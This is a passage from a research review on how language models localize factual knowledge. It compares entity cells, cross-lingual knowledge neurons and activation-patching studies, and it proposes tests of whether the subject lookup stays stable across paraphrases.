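The causal effects were much weaker outside the Qwen family. The table shows how many of the 200 cells passed the suppression test and how many of those also passed an activation test. A cell passed the activation test if activating it restored at least 30 percent of the answer's normal probability and worked clearly better than both no activation and activating another entity's cells. The last column shows how often an altered name led to exactly the same cell.

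| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation | Same cell for altered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | – |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

In OLMo, suppressing a cell also affected recall about the control entity. Even Qwen3-8B, from the same family as Qwen2.5, gave less consistent results.

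This makes it hard to compare entity cells with the evidence for query localization. The clearest entity cells are in Qwen2.5-7B, while the largest share of facts with inconsistent knowledge neurons was in Llama 3 8B. In the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, only five entities passed both tests. The results may therefore differ partly because the models differ, and running both methods on the same model would show how much. Yona and colleagues suggest that the training data might explain the differences, but they did not test this. Llama may also identify entities just as reliably using many neurons at once, which a search for single neurons would miss.

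### Neurons shared between languages

Researchers first looked for fixed neurons by comparing translations. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, the paper on degenerate knowledge neurons, also reported "language-independent" neurons. Using the multilingual models m-BERT and m-GPT, the researchers identified a fact's knowledge neurons in English and in Chinese, then kept those found in both languages. Most were in the last one or two layers.

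Like Dai and colleagues' refining step, this selection guarantees that the neurons are shared, but not that they hold the fact. The team therefore tested the neurons by suppressing and enhancing them. For each of these two edits, they divided the change in the edited fact's probability by the change in an unrelated fact's probability. The score is the sum of the two ratios, so it equals 2 when the edits affect both facts equally.

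| Edited neurons | English, m-BERT | English, m-GPT | Chinese, m-BERT | Chinese, m-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Found in the other language | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Each language's in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

For Chinese, editing the shared neurons worked far better than the alternatives. For English, it affected the intended fact only slightly more than an unrelated one, and editing the two languages' neurons in turn worked better. The paper's claim that editing shared neurons outperforms sequential editing therefore holds only for the Chinese results.

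*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) developed another method for finding language-independent neurons and again found many of them in the last few layers. It reports that a single edit to these neurons can change a fact in every language. Finding shared neurons there is somewhat unexpected, because the last layers determine which word the model outputs, and words differ between languages. One neuron may promote a name in several languages at once, or some of the shared neurons may be general-purpose ones like those Balogh found in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

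*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), which studied concepts rather than individual facts, found that the proportion of neurons shared across languages rises considerably in the middle layers. According to *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025), shared neurons in early models mostly reflected superficial overlap between languages, but in recent models they have become central to performance. The full title of *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) includes the answer "Everywhere", so sharing in the middle layers doesn't mean that those layers lack language-specific features.

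A single neuron can keep the same function across languages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes one in layer 17 that responds to plurals in both English and Russian. Large sets of neurons can also keep a function across wordings. In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026), silencing a set of 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4 percent of the model's total, removed one abstract pattern, such as a tipping point, from the model's answers in several topics and languages. Silencing the same number of random neurons did not. Most of the neurons belonged to several such sets, so only the set as a whole was specific to its pattern. Something similar could be true of facts, but plurals and tipping points are not facts about a particular subject.

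### A stable lookup with a variable readout

Entity cells are early-layer neurons at the subject's name, and each corresponds to an entity rather than a particular fact about it. If Ireland has such a cell, it would be the same for questions about the country's capital and its currency. Both findings could be correct if the knowledge neurons that vary between paraphrases are at the end of the prompt. On this hypothesis, a model first looks up the subject in much the same way however the question is worded, then reads out the answer through components that depend on the question. The enrichment of the subject's vector, described earlier, would come between these two steps.

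Translated questions provide some support. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied three multilingual models, using facts the models recalled correctly. They copied the vector at the last position of an English prompt into a prompt in another language. The vector carried the request, which the model applied to the subject in the other prompt. In the two left-to-right models, the vector represented the relation first and the output language only in later layers. The researchers conclude that the model represents the subject largely independently of language, but that extracting the answer depends on the language.

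*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found a similar order. In Llama 2, the correct answer began to rise in the vocabulary ranking around layer 12, both in English and in the prompt's language. The two rankings diverged only in later layers.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, separated the request from the subject within English. He copied the last position's vector from a question about the language of Japan into a question about the capital of France. When he copied it in a middle layer, the model typically answered "French", combining the new relation with the old country. In the layer where this transfer was strongest, it reached 79 to 86 percent across four models, while the models gave the copied question's own answer ("Japanese" in this example) in at most 11 percent of cases. When he copied the vector in later layers, "Japanese" became the usual answer. By Agarwal's measure,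 the relation began to control the last position of Llama 3 8B at layer 10, and the subject at layer 20.

When he instead copied the vector at the country's name, the answer changed in 90 to 100 percent of cases in early and middle layers. This is unsurprising in the very first layers, because copying a name's vector before the model has processed it is almost the same as changing the word. The middle-layer result is more informative because it shows that the last position still depended on information it had yet to receive from the country's name.

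The most direct test so far comes from Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. (This is a different Chen from the one behind query localization.) They tested whether the internal change caused by replacing one entity with another in one question has the same effect in a different question. In one example, they replaced one piece of software, SLIB, with another, JDeveloper. The published answers give JDeveloper's developer as Oracle Corporation and its programming language as Java.

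The team recorded how the replacement changed the vectors halfway through the model in two questions about one relation. They added this change to a question about the other relation that still named SLIB, and let the remaining layers run. They then compared the resulting shift in the relative probability of the two answers with the shift from actually replacing the name. If replacing the name produces a shift of 3 units and adding the change produces a shift of 2, the error is 1. With no intervention the error would be 3, so the added change removes two thirds of it.

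In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, changes recorded from questions about the other relation removed 42 to 51 percent of the error. Changes recorded from neutral requests such as "Tell me about X." removed almost as much, 39 to 45 percent. The questions differed in the words before the name, so the model evidently computed much of its information about the entity independently of those words.

The missing half could arise without a lookup that varies with the question. By the middle of the model, later words have already received information from the name, so changing the vectors at the name alone can't reproduce the full effect, even when the change comes from the target question itself. Up to that depth, the change transferred from another question did only somewhat worse than the target question's own.

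A further experiment tested whether the later layers' readout depends on the question, by adding the same neutral change to both the developer question and the programming language question. If the later layers ignored the question, both should shift equally towards one of the answers. Suppose the developer question shifts towards Oracle by 3 units and the language question by 1. The shared part of the shift is the average, 2, and each question also moves 1 unit towards its own answer relative to that average. The identical change reproduced some of this question-specific part in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model. It did better than random changes of the same size and than changes for a different entity, though in the smallest Llama model the advantage wasn't statistically significant after a stricter correction.

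The question-specific part was modest, however, and the transfer sometimes failed when the format or the entities changed. In the small models, using unformatted text, changes recorded from another relation mostly reproduced the shared part. The experiment also scored two given answers rather than letting the model answer freely. When the models generated text, a transferred change produced the same answer as the real replacement for only 5 to 23 percent of questions. Because the team changed whole vectors, the results don't show which neurons caused the effect.

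### Two difficulties for the hypothesis

Niwa and colleagues' experiments with years showed that the subject's vector depends somewhat on the question. A strict version of the hypothesis, in which the lookup depends only on the name, is therefore wrong. Two paraphrases of the same question could still lead to nearly the same lookup.

A more serious difficulty is that the hypothesis doesn't specify where the fact is. An entity cell may only identify Ireland, and some other part of the model has to connect Ireland with Dublin. If enrichment makes that connection at the subject's name, the fact could belong to the stable part. But it could also belong to the readout. Fierro and colleagues found that in their left-to-right models, feed-forward layers at the last position extracted the answer for most languages, often before attention did. If those layers contain the fact and use different neurons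 for different wordings, the model could look up the subject the same way each time and the strongest form of query localization could still be true.

### How to test it

A direct test would score neurons separately at the subject's last token and at the end of the prompt, then compare the top-scoring neurons at each position across paraphrases. The hypothesis predicts high overlap at the subject and low overlap at the end. The relation should come before the subject in every wording, as in "The capital of Ireland is" and "The seat of government of Ireland is", because otherwise its wording couldn't affect the neurons at "Ireland". Low overlap at the subject, compared with the overlap between prompts that differ only trivially, would count against the hypothesis.

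Researchers could also take the vector at the subject, "Ireland", from a question about its currency, put it into the question about its capital, and check whether the model still answers "Dublin". If it does, the lookup at the subject supplied what the capital question needed even though the model had been asked about the currency. If the model answers "Dublin" only when the vector comes from a paraphrase of the capital question, the lookup depends on the relation but not on the wording. If it fails even with a paraphrase, the wording matters at the subject too.

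Neither test would rule out that the vector for "Ireland" holds two copies of the capital, each read out for a different wording. Ruling this out would still take a narrow edit to one stored copy, as in the example of Anna's birthplace. Entity cells could help narrow the search, since they show where some models begin to retrieve information about a subject, and whatever connects Ireland with Dublin probably comes after that point.
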